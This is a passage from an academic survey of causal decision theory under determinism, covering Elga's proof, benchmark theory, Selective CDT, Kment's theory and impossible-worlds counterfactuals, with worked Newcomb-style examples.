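In a suppositional theory, holding an opinion fixed means that the agent's credence stays the same whichever option she supposes. She is certain that she can't influence R or L, so both should keep their credences. In terms of the table,

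Cr(R) = a + b = d

Cr(L) = a = e.

Substituting these into d + e + f = 1 gives (a + b) + a + f = 1, so

Cr(L) = a = ½ − (b + f)/2 ≤ ½.

So an agent can hold both R and L fixed only if her credence in L is no more than one half. There is also a quick way to see this. On the supposition that she raises her hand, L is true only if R is, so Cr(L) can't be more than Cr(R). On the supposition that she keeps it down, L is true only if R is false, so Cr(L) can't be more than Cr(not-R). Cr(R) and Cr(not-R) add up to 1, so one of them is at most one half, and so Cr(L) is too.

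Elga's result doesn't involve utilities, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about what the agent should choose. It also shows that people don't have to be sure of determinism to face the dilemma Schwarz describes in *Decision-making under determinism*, about holding both the past and the laws fixed. They face it if they think one deterministic theory is even slightly more likely than not.

The first case seems to be a genuine decision. A person can raise her hand or keep it down, she wants to be right, and she has good evidence about which answer is right. Elga points out that one could conclude that the two cases aren't genuine decisions, because no set of dependency hypotheses represents both properly. But in the first case, it seems more likely that the theory has failed to represent her decision than that she doesn't have one to make.

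### What each way out costs

At least one of the three assumptions has to go, and Elga attaches a cost to giving up each.

1. *Reject the first verdict.* Someone could claim that her choice does influence the laws, as some Humeans suggest, or that counterfactual dependence should guide her instead of causation. The cost is having to accept one of two unappealing claims. Either nobody could be in her situation, or a person who thinks L more likely than not, and is sure that she can't influence it, isn't required to bet on it at equal stakes.

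2. *Reject the second verdict.* Evidentialists are happy to do this. A causalist could do it by adopting Dorr's view of counterfactuals, or by leaving certain possibilities out of the calculation, as Sandgren and Williamson and Kment propose. The cost is abandoning the two-boxer's reasoning in a case that meets all of its conditions. Elga suggests one might put up with this because the agent's values are so eccentric.

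3. *Reject suppositional theories.* This keeps both verdicts, but someone has to find a replacement. Bales, who hopes for one, warned that it might require substantial changes to existing theories. Some philosophers use impossible worlds, but Elga thinks that this gives up fairly fundamental assumptions, so its appeal depends on whether anyone can provide new foundations. Another option is to let the agent suppose things differently in different decisions, holding the laws fixed when she bets on L and the past fixed in Newcomb on the past. The difficulty is to explain how the decision determines what she holds fixed, especially when it combines elements of both cases. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, and McNamara have since explored related ideas.

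Elga considers all three options viable and doesn't choose between them, though he admits that as a causal decision theorist he wishes he didn't have to choose. The first seems the hardest to accept, because the verdict about R reflects a core commitment of CDT, and someone who isn't already a causalist has much less reason to mind losing it than losing the verdict about L.

### Benchmark theory

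Elga's main example of a theory outside the family is benchmark theory, which Ralph Wedgwood published in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem* (2013). The title refers to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes he lived in better times and Gandalf replies that people can decide only what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood takes this to mean that a person choosing between options should ignore whether the facts outside her control are good or bad for her, and consider only how her options compare given those facts.

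His theory therefore scores an option in each state by how far it is above or below a benchmark. With two options, the benchmark is the average of their values in that state. The theory then weights these scores by the agent's credence in each state *given that she takes the option*, as EDT does:

B(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × (u(A & S) − b(S)),

where b(S) is the benchmark in state S. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the average whether or not the million is there, and taking one box is $500 below it. So the player should take both boxes, however reliable the predictor is. The theory isn't suppositional because an option's score depends partly on what the other options would have brought in the same state.

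Wedgwood designed benchmark theory to deal with an example of Andy Egan's. A woman can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, while not pressing is worth 0. She thinks she probably isn't a psychopath, but she is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button. According to CDT, she should press if her credence that she is a psychopath is below 0.1. On benchmark theory, if she presses, she is almost certainly in the state where pressing is 45 below the average. If she doesn't press, she is almost certainly in the state where not pressing is only 5 below. She therefore shouldn't press, which Wedgwood thinks is clearly the right answer.

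The theory also gives both verdicts that causalists want about determinism. For the bet on L, let the states be L and not-L. Endorsing L is 0.5 above the average if L is true and 0.5 below it if L is false. If her credence in L is 0.98 whichever option she chooses, endorsing scores 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.48, and denying scores −0.48. For Newcomb on the past, let the states be R and not-R. Keeping her hand down is T/2 above the average in both states, so she should take the bonus.

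### Problems with the benchmark

Elga acknowledges that benchmark theory has its own difficulties, especially a counterexample Robert Bassett proposed in 2015. Schwarz gives several others in his post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. One changes a single number in Egan's case, so that killing all the psychopaths is worth 100 to the woman if she isn't one. Pressing the button still scores −45, but not pressing now scores −50, so the theory tells her to press. Yet pressing is still virtually certain to kill her. If her likely death was a decisive reason not to press before, it is hard to see why it should stop being one because she would value the result more if she weren't a psychopath.

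Adding a terrible third option to the case with Egan's original numbers causes further trouble. The option is worth −210 if she is a psychopath and −10 if she isn't, and taking it is no evidence either way. It lowers the average for the psychopath state so much that pressing becomes better than not pressing. Wedgwood recognised the problem and proposed leaving out of the average any option that she is virtually certain not to take, and any option that another *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good in every state and better in some. He also argued that adding an option creates a different decision, so the ranking of the old options may change. Schwarz agrees that it sometimes may, but thinks it clearly shouldn't in cases like this one.

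Leaving out dominated options doesn't help with another of his examples. A person can press a red button, press a green button, or press neither. Her twin faces the same options in another room, and she is confident that they will both choose the same one.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
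| Press neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |

The averages in the three columns are $5, $5 and −$10. If she presses red, she expects to be in the first column and get $5 more than the average. If she presses green, she expects to be in the second and get the average. If she presses neither, she expects to be in the third and get $10 more than the average, so benchmark theory recommends pressing neither. But then she expects to get nothing, when pressing red would have brought her $10. EDT and sensible versions of CDT both recommend red. She seems to be choosing an option because it looks good compared with losing $40 by pressing green, which she had no interest in doing.

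In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow develops a related theory that avoids this mistake. With two options, it agrees with Wedgwood's theory if the benchmark is the average. With more, it compares the options in pairs, measures how strongly each comparison favours one of them, and drops the weakest comparisons if they would make her preferences circular. In the twin case, "neither" beats green by 45 and red beats "neither" by 20. Red and green tie, but that tie would complete a circle, so the theory drops it and recommends red. Gallow admits that in some esoteric cases his theory favours an option that does worse than another in every state, though he thinks this can be the rational choice.

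Benchmark theory has a more basic problem with the bets on determinism, which Gallow's theory shares. It gave the right verdicts because the states were L and not-L in one case and R and not-R in the other. Lewis's formula gives the same verdicts with those states, so the benchmark isn't needed. But we still need a reason for choosing those states. Wedgwood requires that the agent be certain she can't influence which state is actual, and that she know the value of each option in each state. In Newcomb on the past, a different set of three states also meets these requirements: L is true; L is false and R is true; L and R are both false. If L is true, raising her hand brings M and keeping it down brings only T. If her credence in L is 0.98 and the prize is large enough, benchmark theory with these states recommends raising her hand and giving up the bonus.

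## Leaving out what the facts rule out: Selective CDT and Kment's theory

States that describe both the past and the laws cause a further problem, because such a state can rule out one of the options. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem thinks it 30% likely that the past and the laws determine her to take only the opaque box. In CDT, the expected utility of taking both boxes depends partly on how good it would be to take both in that state. But there is no possible world in which she is determined to take only one box and takes both, so there is no outcome for her to value.

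A missing value does no harm if its probability is zero. EDT avoids the trouble this way, because her credence in that state is zero given that she takes both boxes. On the two-boxer's reasoning, however, she should keep the same credence in any state she can't influence, whichever option she is evaluating, and she can't influence the past or the laws. The sum for taking both boxes therefore includes 0.3 times an undefined quantity, so the whole sum is undefined. Solomon calls this CDT's predetermination problem. It affects convinced determinists and anyone else who thinks that something *might* have determined her choice.

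Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, had already noticed that under determinism one of the values a deliberating agent tries to estimate is undefined. He concluded that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate. A compatibilist won't accept that. Solomon considers three less drastic responses but thinks each has a serious drawback.

### What to do about the missing value

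An agent could assume, whatever her evidence, that nothing has determined her present choice. Joyce takes roughly this view when he argues that someone whose choice was predetermined could not have done better. Kment objects with a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism wins $1 million if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1 million if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who is nearly certain of determinism but evaluates her options as if it were false would bet on indeterminism, risking $1 million to win $1.

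Sandgren and Williamson describe a case in which each state rules out just one of three options.

| | State that rules out A | State that rules out B | State that rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each state rules out one option, so she can't sensibly assume that all three are open. But she still has a real choice, because the other two remain open whichever state is actual. If she thinks the three states are equally likely, A scores 33.3 and the others score 6.7 each, so CDT recommends A. This is bad advice, because the only way to get the 100 is to take A in the state that rules A out.

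A second response is to fill the gap with what would have happened if a law had failed. On the small-miracle account, for example, Bet 1 would have won Alice $10 if P is true. Solomon objects that counting such outcomes gives the wrong results in Ahmed's cases.

The third response is to give the contradictory combinations no weight. According to Solomon, this means giving up the reasoning that justifies taking both boxes unconditionally. Sandgren and Williamson choose this response, and so does Kment, so the main question about their theories is how much of that reasoning they can keep.

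### Selective CDT

Sandgren and Williamson introduce their theory with Simone, who is convinced that the laws are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a proposition about the past in which she has a credence of 0.99. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. But she knows that if H is true, H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. Sandgren and Williamson think that even if she would win a car by betting, this gives her no reason to bet, because she could win only if a law failed, and it would be wishful to act in the hope of that. The only result of betting that she should take seriously is losing $10, so she should refuse.

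Their theory, Selective CDT, turns this into a rule. To evaluate an option A, the agent goes through three steps.

1. She finds every dependency hypothesis K on which doing A would involve a breach of the actual laws. Let D(A) be the proposition that one of these hypotheses is true.
2. She sets those hypotheses aside and scales up her credences in the others so that they again add up to 1.
3. She calculates the expected utility of A from these new credences.

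In symbols,

U_S(A) = Σ Cr(K | not-D(A)) × u(A & K),

where K ranges over the hypotheses that remain. She may choose the option with the highest score, provided that at least one hypothesis leaves it open. Under CDT, she can ignore a hypothesis only by giving it a credence of zero, which removes it for every option. Under Selective CDT, she can drop a hypothesis when she evaluates one option and keep it when she evaluates another.

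In Alice's case, P rules out Bet 1 and not-P rules out Bet 2. So

U_S(Bet 1) = Cr(not-P | not-P) × (−1) = −1

U_S(Bet 2) = Cr(P | P) × 1 = 1

and she should take Bet 2. In the case with three options, A scores 0 and the others score 10 each.

The answer to Newcomb's problem changes if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, because the contents of the opaque box then don't guarantee what the player will choose. She therefore leaves out no outcomes, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000, as under CDT. Similarly, a convinced determinist believes that some of the outcomes would break the laws of nature, but Sandgren and Williamson tell her to take them all seriously as long as she doesn't know which ones would.

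The theory also covers people who are unsure about determinism. Suppose Alice considers a third hypothesis, on which nothing determines her choice, Bet 1 would win $10 and Bet 2 would lose $10. She thinks the past is as likely to have determined her to take Bet 1 as Bet 2. If her credence in the third hypothesis is 1%, Bet 1 is worth −$0.78 and Bet 2 is worth $0.78. If it is 10%, Bet 1 is worth $1 and Bet 2 is worth −$1. CDT recommends Bet 1 however unlikely the third hypothesis is.

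### Impossible or merely unlikely?

A critic might say that this is really EDT, since P drops out of the evaluation of Bet 1 just when taking Bet 1 would be conclusive evidence against P. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the agent drops the combination because of what she already believes the laws allow, not because of the evidence her act would provide. The two theories can therefore differ when a player in Newcomb's problem is certain that the predictor is right, but only because of his perfect record. EDT recommends taking one box, but selective CDT can still recommend taking both, because she doesn't think a mistake would break any law.

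Ahmed argued in 2015 that any fallible predictor amounts to a lottery between a predictor who is certain to be right and one who is certain to be wrong. If the player used these two possibilities as her states, dropping the contradictory combinations would lead her to take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson answer that these states are not dependency hypotheses, because they don't specify what each option would bring about. Their answer seems right, but it makes the theory's advice depend heavily on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities.

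It is harder to decide how sure she has to be that an outcome would break the laws. Suppose Alice is only 99% confident that P determines her to take Bet 2, and 99% confident that not-P determines her to take Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson suggest three views without choosing between them.

On the strict view, she may drop an outcome only if she is certain that it would involve a breach. If she is any less than certain, she keeps every outcome and takes Bet 1, as in an ordinary Newcomb problem. Sandgren and Williamson defend this sudden change by saying that a drop from 100% to 99% confidence can turn an impossible outcome into a possible one. But hardly anyone is certain of a deterministic theory, so most people who believe in determinism would choose the same way under Selective CDT as under CDT.

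A threshold view lets an agent ignore an outcome if she is confident enough, say 99%, that it would break a law. The number is hard to choose, and the view also creates a problem for determinists in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose the player is certain of determinism and thinks herself equally likely to take one box or both. If the opaque box is full, it is 99% likely that she will take only that box, and therefore 99% likely that the past and the laws determine her to do so. With a threshold of 99%, she should ignore the possibility of getting both the million and the thousand. She should likewise ignore the possibility of taking one box and finding it empty, so she should take one box. Sandgren and Williamson come close to granting this. They say that if someone is 98% confident that winning big by taking both boxes would break a law, it may be indeterminate whether she should take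 both.

Their third suggestion is that she may drop an outcome if she *knows* that it would break a law. This could help a physicist who knows a deterministic theory without being certain of it, though the advice then depends on what it takes to know such a theory.

### Kment's theory

Kment thinks that causal decision theorists, who usually say that an agent should choose the option with the best effects, have misunderstood why causation matters. In his counterexample, which resembles Ahmed's assassin with a backup, someone could cause an improvement in the world by pressing a button, but the improvement will happen even if she doesn't, so she has no more reason to press than not to. Kment thinks causation matters because it determines which facts an agent has to accept. If she is certain of a fact that her decision can't affect, she should remain certain of it whichever option she supposes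 she takes. He counts the laws among these facts.

Kment then imagines a perfectly rational adviser who shares the agent's values and knows every fact beyond the agent's influence. The agent should value each option by estimating what this adviser would think it worth. But if those facts rule the option out, the adviser has no value to give it. Kment's solution is for the agent to assume that the option is compatible with the facts, so that there is a value to estimate. For an option A, let ◇A be the proposition that some possible world contains both A and all the actual facts beyond the agent's influence. She should evaluate A by its expected value given ◇A.

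If she is certain that the facts leave every option open, ◇A tells her nothing new, and she follows CDT. If she is certain that they determine her choice, ◇A is true only if she does A, so assuming ◇A is the same as assuming A, and she follows EDT. In general, let Det be the proposition that facts beyond her influence determine her choice. Then

U_K(A) = Cr(Det | ◇A) × V(A | Det) + Cr(not-Det | ◇A) × U(A | not-Det),

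where V(A | Det) is the value of A under EDT on the assumption that Det is true, and U(A | not-Det) is its value under CDT on the assumption that Det is false.

Alice is certain of Det, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, as under Selective CDT. In Newcomb's problem the two theories can disagree. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the player thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. Kment calculates that if the player is certain that the facts don't determine her choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that they do determine it, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

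He says that the advice between these extremes depends on the details of her credences. The middle row of this table is for the case where she thinks each choice equally likely and the predictor is just as reliable whether or not the facts determine her choice.

| Credence in Det | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $502,462 | $498,538 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

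With these numbers, taking one box is better if her credence in Det is above about 0.2%, because the prize is so much larger than the extra thousand. Few people who have thought about free will could be 99.8% sure that the past and the laws leave their choices open. Kment presents Newcomb's problem as evidence for CDT, but on his theory most such people should take one box.

Under Selective CDT, a determinist facing this predictor should take both boxes, at least on the strict view. The theories' recommendations differ because Selective CDT drops a combination only if the agent can tell that the laws exclude it. Kment asks her to assume that the facts allow the option, even if she has no idea which facts they are. If she is certain of determinism, that assumption is strong evidence about what the predictor did.

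### Almost determined

Kment's theory also treats facts that determine a choice very differently from facts that almost determine it. Suppose the player is certain that, just before she decides, she has a 99.99% or even a 99.9999% chance of taking a particular option. Nothing determines her choice, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. But if she becomes certain that the facts determine her choice, taking one box becomes better by $979,000. Teddy Seidenfeld objected to jumps of this kind in 1984.

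Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising because the agent's relevant credences change just as suddenly. While an option has any chance, it is compatible with the facts, and assuming that it is compatible gives her no information about the opaque box. Once the facts determine her choice, assuming that they allow her to take one box makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full.

The reply explains the jump, but a critic can still ask why she should rely on credences that change so abruptly. When the chance is 99.9999%, her choice is already excellent evidence about the box. Kment tells her to ignore that evidence because her choice doesn't cause the money to be there, but it doesn't cause that under determinism either. The strict version of Selective CDT has a similar difficulty, since it treats a breach of law that is certain differently from one that is nearly certain.

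### A predictor who reads the determining facts

In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) accepts that Selective CDT avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and lets people deliberate about choices that the past determines. But he doubts that it recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. That recommendation was the main reason for adopting CDT.

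It is easy to find a version that supports this doubt. Suppose the predictor examines last week's state of the world, which together with known deterministic laws settles what the player will do. He never misreads it, and he fills the opaque box only if it determines her to take that box alone. She is certain of all this. A full box then rules out taking both, and an empty one rules out taking only the opaque box. So

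U_S(one box) = 1,000,000

U_S(both boxes) = 1,000

and Selective CDT tells her to take one box. Yet the box is already full or empty, she can't influence which, and both boxes together still contain $1,000 more than one.

Sandgren and Williamson can't easily treat this case differently from Alice's, because in both the agent is certain that the better-looking outcome would require breaking the laws of nature. If hoping for $10 from Bet 1 is wishful thinking for Alice, then so is hoping for $1,001,000 for this player. Someone who is sure that the player should take both boxes therefore has a reason to doubt the argument about Alice.

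The advice also depends on whether the predictor can make a mistake. If he misreads the past once in a million cases, a full box no longer strictly rules out taking both. On the strict view, Selective CDT then recommends taking both boxes, and it is hard to believe that such a rare error should change the advice.

Kment discusses a very similar case and accepts that the player should take one box. He doesn't see this as a problem, because he doesn't think that taking both boxes is always rational. He notes that some philosophers who would normally take both are tempted to take one when they are certain that the predictor is right. In his theory, however, the player should take one box if the facts determine her choice, even if the predictor is sometimes wrong.

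Changing where the agent moves the credence she takes away from contradictory combinations could save two-boxing, but only if the predictor can misread the past. When she evaluates taking both boxes, she could move the credence from "the past determines me to take one box, and the opaque box is full" to other states in which the box is full. The million would then be equally likely under either option, so she would take both. But if the predictor never misreads the past, no state in which the opaque box is full is consistent with her taking both boxes, so she has nowhere to move that credence.

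### Giving up causal dominance

Two-boxers accept the principle of causal dominance, which says that an agent should choose an option that is better in every state she can't influence. Bet 1 pays more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so anyone who recommends Bet 2 has to reject or limit this principle.

Sandgren and Williamson think that they keep what matters about causal decision theory. They say that an agent should still judge options by what they would bring about, but only after facts about the actual world have limited which outcomes count. A causalist who favours Bet 1 will want to know why she should apply that limit first. They answer that acting in the hope of breaking a law is wishful. She can reply that she has no such hope and takes Bet 1 because it pays more whatever the past was like.

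Kment says that the principle is false and uses Alice's case as evidence. He replaces it with a restricted version that applies only if the agent's credence in each state is the same whether she assumes that the facts allow one option or assumes that they allow the other. A player who is certain that nothing determines her choice meets this condition, so she can still use the dominance argument for taking both boxes. A player who is certain of determinism doesn't meet it, because assuming that the facts allow her to take one box makes her more confident that it is full.

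In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells also give counterexamples to the unrestricted principle of causal dominance, but they defend taking both boxes with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. So giving up causal dominance doesn't commit anyone to taking one box. It doesn't automatically support Bet 2 either, because if the actual value of a bet is what it would pay given how the past actually was, the value of Bet 1 is still $9 higher.

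### The bet on L again

Selective CDT has trouble with the physicist's bet on L. Kment reads the theory as dropping an outcome only if the agent is certain that reaching it would break a law. The physicist can't drop the outcome in which she denies L and is right, because L might be false, and then she could reach that outcome without breaking a law. So she drops nothing, and in the worked example her options get the same scores as under CDT, 0.49 for endorsing L and 0.51 for denying it.

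Sandgren and Williamson's formula drops combinations of options and hypotheses that the facts rule out. Suppose the hypotheses are that she would be right either way, that she would be wrong either way, and that she would be right only if she denied L. On the small-miracle account, she would be right either way only if L is true and she endorses it, in which case denying L would breach L. If she drops the combinations that are ruled out, endorsing L scores 0.96 and denying it scores 0.04. But these hypotheses aren't independent of her choice, since the first is true only if she endorses L, so they fail the test that ruled out L and not-L as states. Williamson and Sandgren deal with this bet separately, by changing how CDT evaluates certain counterfactuals.

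Kment objects that using one change for Alice and another for the physicist is not a unified solution. He adds a case that he thinks neither change can handle. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 40% chance of landing heads, and the agent hasn't seen the result. She is certain of determinism. Raising her hand wins her $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins her $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, and raising is worth $0.40. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, and lowering is worth $0.60.

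Kment's theory gives these values, but CDT doesn't. If the agent thinks P as likely as not, CDT values raising at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = $0.70 and lowering at 0.5 × 0.6 = $0.30. On his reading, Selective CDT agrees with CDT, because the coin allows either option to win or lose without breaking a law. Dropping combinations instead of outcomes still gives the wrong values, about $0.57 for raising and $0.43 for lowering. The agent could get the right answer by using finer states that describe P and the coin separately, but dependency hypotheses don't distinguish states in which each option would have the same result.

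Kment's own theory usually makes good recommendations about L. Suppose the physicist's credence in L is 0.98, she thinks each choice equally likely, and both options are compatible with the facts if L is false. The possibilities that allow her to endorse L have a total credence of 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51, 0.49 of which comes from possibilities where L is true. Endorsing L is therefore worth 0.49/0.51, or about 0.96, and denying it is worth about 0.04. Kment's theory is suppositional, so Elga's proof implies that it can't also recommend taking the bonus in Newcomb on the past, however large the prize.

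But Kment's theory sometimes recommends denying L to someone who thinks it true. In one of his examples, the agent has the following credences:

- 0.6 that L is true and the past determines her to deny it;
- 0.1 that L is true and the past determines her to endorse it;
- 0.3 that L is false, the laws are chancy, and she has a one-in-seven chance of endorsing it.

Her credence in L is 0.7, and it stays at 0.7 whichever option she chooses. Under EDT, endorsing L is therefore worth 0.7 and denying it 0.3. To evaluate endorsing under Kment's theory, she sets aside the first possibility, so endorsing is worth 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. To evaluate denying, she sets aside the second, so denying is worth 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Under Kment's theory, then, she should deny L, which goes against both her unconditional and her conditional credences.

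Kment finds this plausible on reflection and rejects the Causal Betting Principle, which requires Alice to endorse L. He argues that the principle also fails for an even bet on P. Suppose she thinks P is more likely than not and can bet on it only by raising her hand. The principle requires her to raise it, but she is certain to lose if she does.

That is a good reason to doubt the principle, but it is weaker support for denying L here. Alice would be certain to lose by following the principle, whereas this agent has a 70% chance of being right if she endorses L and only a 30% chance if she denies it. Given that she endorses L, the second possibility is more than twice as likely as the third, because she is certain to endorse L under the second and has only a one-in-seven chance of endorsing it under the third. Kment still treats the third as three times as likely as the second when he evaluates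 endorsing L, because this connection between her choice and the laws isn't causal. But he does take into account that endorsing L would rule out the first possibility, even though that connection isn't causal either.

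## Holding both the past and the laws fixed

Williamson and Sandgren offer two solutions to the bet on L. One relies on two claims that most people would find obvious: if the physicist had chosen differently, the laws of nature would have been the same, and so would the distant past. Lewis rejected the claim about the laws, and Dorr rejects the claim about the past. Each rejection leads CDT to recommend a bad bet. If both claims are true, CDT can recommend endorsing L and endorsing S.

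Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explains why it is hard to accept both. Suppose that the laws are deterministic, that nothing ever breaks them, and that the physicist in fact endorses L. Each of the following then seems true:

1. If she hadn't endorsed L, there would have been no miracle.
2. If she hadn't endorsed L, the initial state of the universe would have been the same.
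3. If she hadn't endorsed L, something would have been different.
4. If two things would have been true had she chosen differently, and together they entail another, then that would have been true as well.

But the initial state and the absence of miracles together entail everything that actually happens. So claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that everything would have been the same if she hadn't endorsed L, which contradicts claim 3.

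Giving up claim 3 would make matters worse, because all her options would then have the same expected utility. That leaves claim 4, a principle of ordinary reasoning that the standard accounts of counterfactuals accept. For example, if she would have been outdoors and it would have been raining, then surely she would have been outdoors in the rain. Anyone who keeps the first three claims has to say that such reasoning sometimes fails.

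### Impossible worlds

Nolan, in *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*, argues that people hold both the past and the laws fixed when they talk about what would have happened. Nobody tries to change the amount of petrol in a car by changing the laws of nature. A man who finds his umbrella in his bag may say that if he had left it in the bar, it would have been the third he had lost that month. This is true only if he would still have lost the other two. Nolan also wants such claims to make sense if determinism is true. If the past and the laws determine that the man keeps his umbrella, no possible world meets all these requirements, so Nolan uses impossible worlds.

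An impossible world is a way things could not have been. We can model one as a set of propositions that need not include everything its members entail. Nolan has independent reasons to want such worlds, because some claims about impossible situations seem true and others false. For example, if 27 × 4 were 131, then 131 would be a composite number, but it wouldn't follow that 27 × 4 was also 1,310. We seem to be considering an arithmetic that differs from ours only as much as the supposition requires.

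On Nolan's account, the closest worlds in which someone chooses differently meet these conditions:

- the actual laws are true there;
- everything before the time of the choice is as it actually was;
- she makes the different choice;
- nothing in the set of propositions says that a law has been broken;
- what happens afterwards follows from the choice and the laws in the usual way.

Lewis had dismissed worlds of this kind in a sentence, writing that if he had raised his hand, there would still have been no true contradictions. Nolan replies that this objection doesn't apply to his proposal, because a set of propositions can include the claim that no contradictions are true even though its members contradict one another.

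Nolan's reason for this is that when we ask what would have followed from a different choice, we usually ignore the details of how that choice would have come about. We require the same past, the same laws and a normal future, without checking whether all three are possible together. That seems a fair description of how people talk. A causalist also has her own reason to require the same past and laws, because CDT requires her to hold fixed what she can't influence.

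### Which impossible worlds are closest?

A decision theory based on impossible worlds must rank them by how close they are to ours. Williamson and Sandgren reject the idea that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. If it were true, the closest world in which the physicist denies L would still have a small miracle or a different past, and adding impossible worlds would change nothing. They instead give priority to matching the actual laws and past, even if only an impossible world can match both.

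Williamson and Sandgren also need to limit how much impossibility they allow. Suppose the physicist endorses L. A world in which she denies L *and* endorses it matches the actual world in one more respect than a world in which she only denies it. If the contradictory worlds were the closest, she would still win there by endorsing L, and CDT could again imply that denying it does no worse. Williamson and Sandgren therefore add a principle called Localised Impossibility. Other things being equal, the more impossible facts a world contains, the further it is from ours. The closest worlds in which she chooses differently then contain one impossibility, the conflict between her choice and the past and the laws, and are otherwise as similar as they can be to possible worlds.

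With this ranking, the physicist would win by endorsing L if and only if L is true, and by denying it if and only if L is false. If her credence in L is 0.98, endorsing L scores 0.98 and denying it scores 0.02, as on Dorr's view, so CDT recommends endorsing L. But with this ranking the same calculation also works for S in Betting on History, because the closest worlds keep the exact state of the past too.

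The proposal also avoids Ahmed's argument from Weak Causal Dominance, which depended on there being no pair of worlds with the same past in which the physicist would lose by denying L and win by endorsing it. Once impossible worlds count, there are such pairs. Their members share L and the whole past but differ in what she writes, so the principle no longer supports denial. Ahmed could reply that he meant the principle to compare only possible worlds. Williamson and Sandgren would then have to reject it, but they could explain that it goes wrong by leaving out the comparison that matters to the physicist.

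The proposal escapes Elga's proof in a similar way. Elga assigned a probability of zero to any combination of L, R and a choice that no possible world contains. Suppose instead that the agent assigns the same probabilities whichever choice she considers: 0.49 to L and R both true, 0.49 to L true and R false, and 0.01 to each of the two combinations in which L is false. Endorsing L then scores 0.98, and R has a probability of 0.5 whether she raises her hand or keeps it down. She should therefore endorse L and take the bonus in Newcomb on the past, which are the verdicts a causalist wants.

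But she gets them by giving a probability of 0.49 to the impossible combination in which L is true, R is false and she raises her hand. The usual theory of credence treats propositions as sets of possible worlds and gives all impossible combinations a probability of zero, so Elga was right to ask for new foundations. Williamson and Sandgren describe how to rank impossible worlds but do not replace the usual theory.

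Schwarz had sketched a related proposal in *Decision-making under determinism*. It starts from the decision table and does not require worlds in which the agent chooses differently. Suppose one state in the table is that L is true and the past determines her to endorse it. The table's entry for denying L in this state is a false statement, even though the state entails that she won't deny it. To justify that entry, Schwarz suggests that the laws of nature may specify what would follow if one event were replaced by another. If a denial replaced her endorsement, the result would be a false statement, because L is true and her words would have their normal meaning.

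He also considers using conditional chances, as Skyrms did. Skyrms's theory gave no advice about L because it required dividing by zero. If we treat conditional chances as basic instead of defining them by division, we can say that the chance of being wrong given a denial is 1 even when the chance of a denial is 0. Williamson and Sandgren suggest the same repair. But Schwarz points out that Skyrms's own analysis of chance doesn't seem to support this value, so anyone who adopts the repair needs another account of where it comes from.

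### Betting on the actual world

Williamson and Sandgren's other solution keeps possible worlds and small miracles but changes what the physicist is betting on. Scientists who argue about the laws of nature are arguing about the laws of the actual world, not the laws of a world where people act differently. So perhaps the physicist should take her bet to be on the proposition that the actual world obeys L, which Williamson and Sandgren write as L@.

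The word "actual" works here as it does in "If the shelf had been longer, it would have been longer than it actually is", where "actually" refers to the real shelf even though we are imagining a different one. Suppose that L is true and the physicist endorses it. On the small-miracle account, if she had denied L, a law would have been broken. But the actual world, where she endorses L, would still be a world that obeys L, so L@ would still have been true and she would have lost by denying it. The truth of L@ does not depend on her choice, so CDT again gives 0.98 to endorsing and 0.02 to denying. The bet on S needs no rewording, since the small-miracle account already holds the distant past fixed.

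Williamson and Sandgren support this reading by pointing out that it makes a difference only for unusual bets, such as bets on the laws. Whether it rains tomorrow doesn't depend on how someone bets, so it doesn't matter whether she takes a bet on rain to be about rain or about rain in the actual world.

This reading raises a technical problem. The claim that *this* world obeys L is either necessarily true or necessarily false, because its truth depends only on what the actual world is like. A theory that treats propositions as sets of possible worlds would therefore give L@ a probability of 1 or 0, but the physicist's credence is somewhere in between. Williamson and Sandgren's solution presupposes that some theory of credence allows intermediate values for such claims. That is reasonable, since people are uncertain about many claims that could not have been otherwise, but it means that this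 solution too needs more than the standard framework.

A more serious difficulty is that the physicist cares about *writing the truth*. If she had denied L and a small miracle had occurred, she would have written that L is false, and L would have been false in her world. Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge that she could complain about being counted wrong for saying something true of her own world. They think this only shows how odd it is to assess such words from someone else's standpoint. But when Dorr discussed the invented word "actualistic", he asked whether a person's sentence would have been true in the world where she used it. By that test, denying L would have been right, so the new reading doesn't help someone who aims to write true sentences.

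### A bet that is not a decision?

One can easily keep the original reading by stipulating that the bet is on L and not on L@. Williamson and Sandgren call this case Betting on Laws*. On the small-miracle account, CDT still seems to permit the physicist to deny L here.

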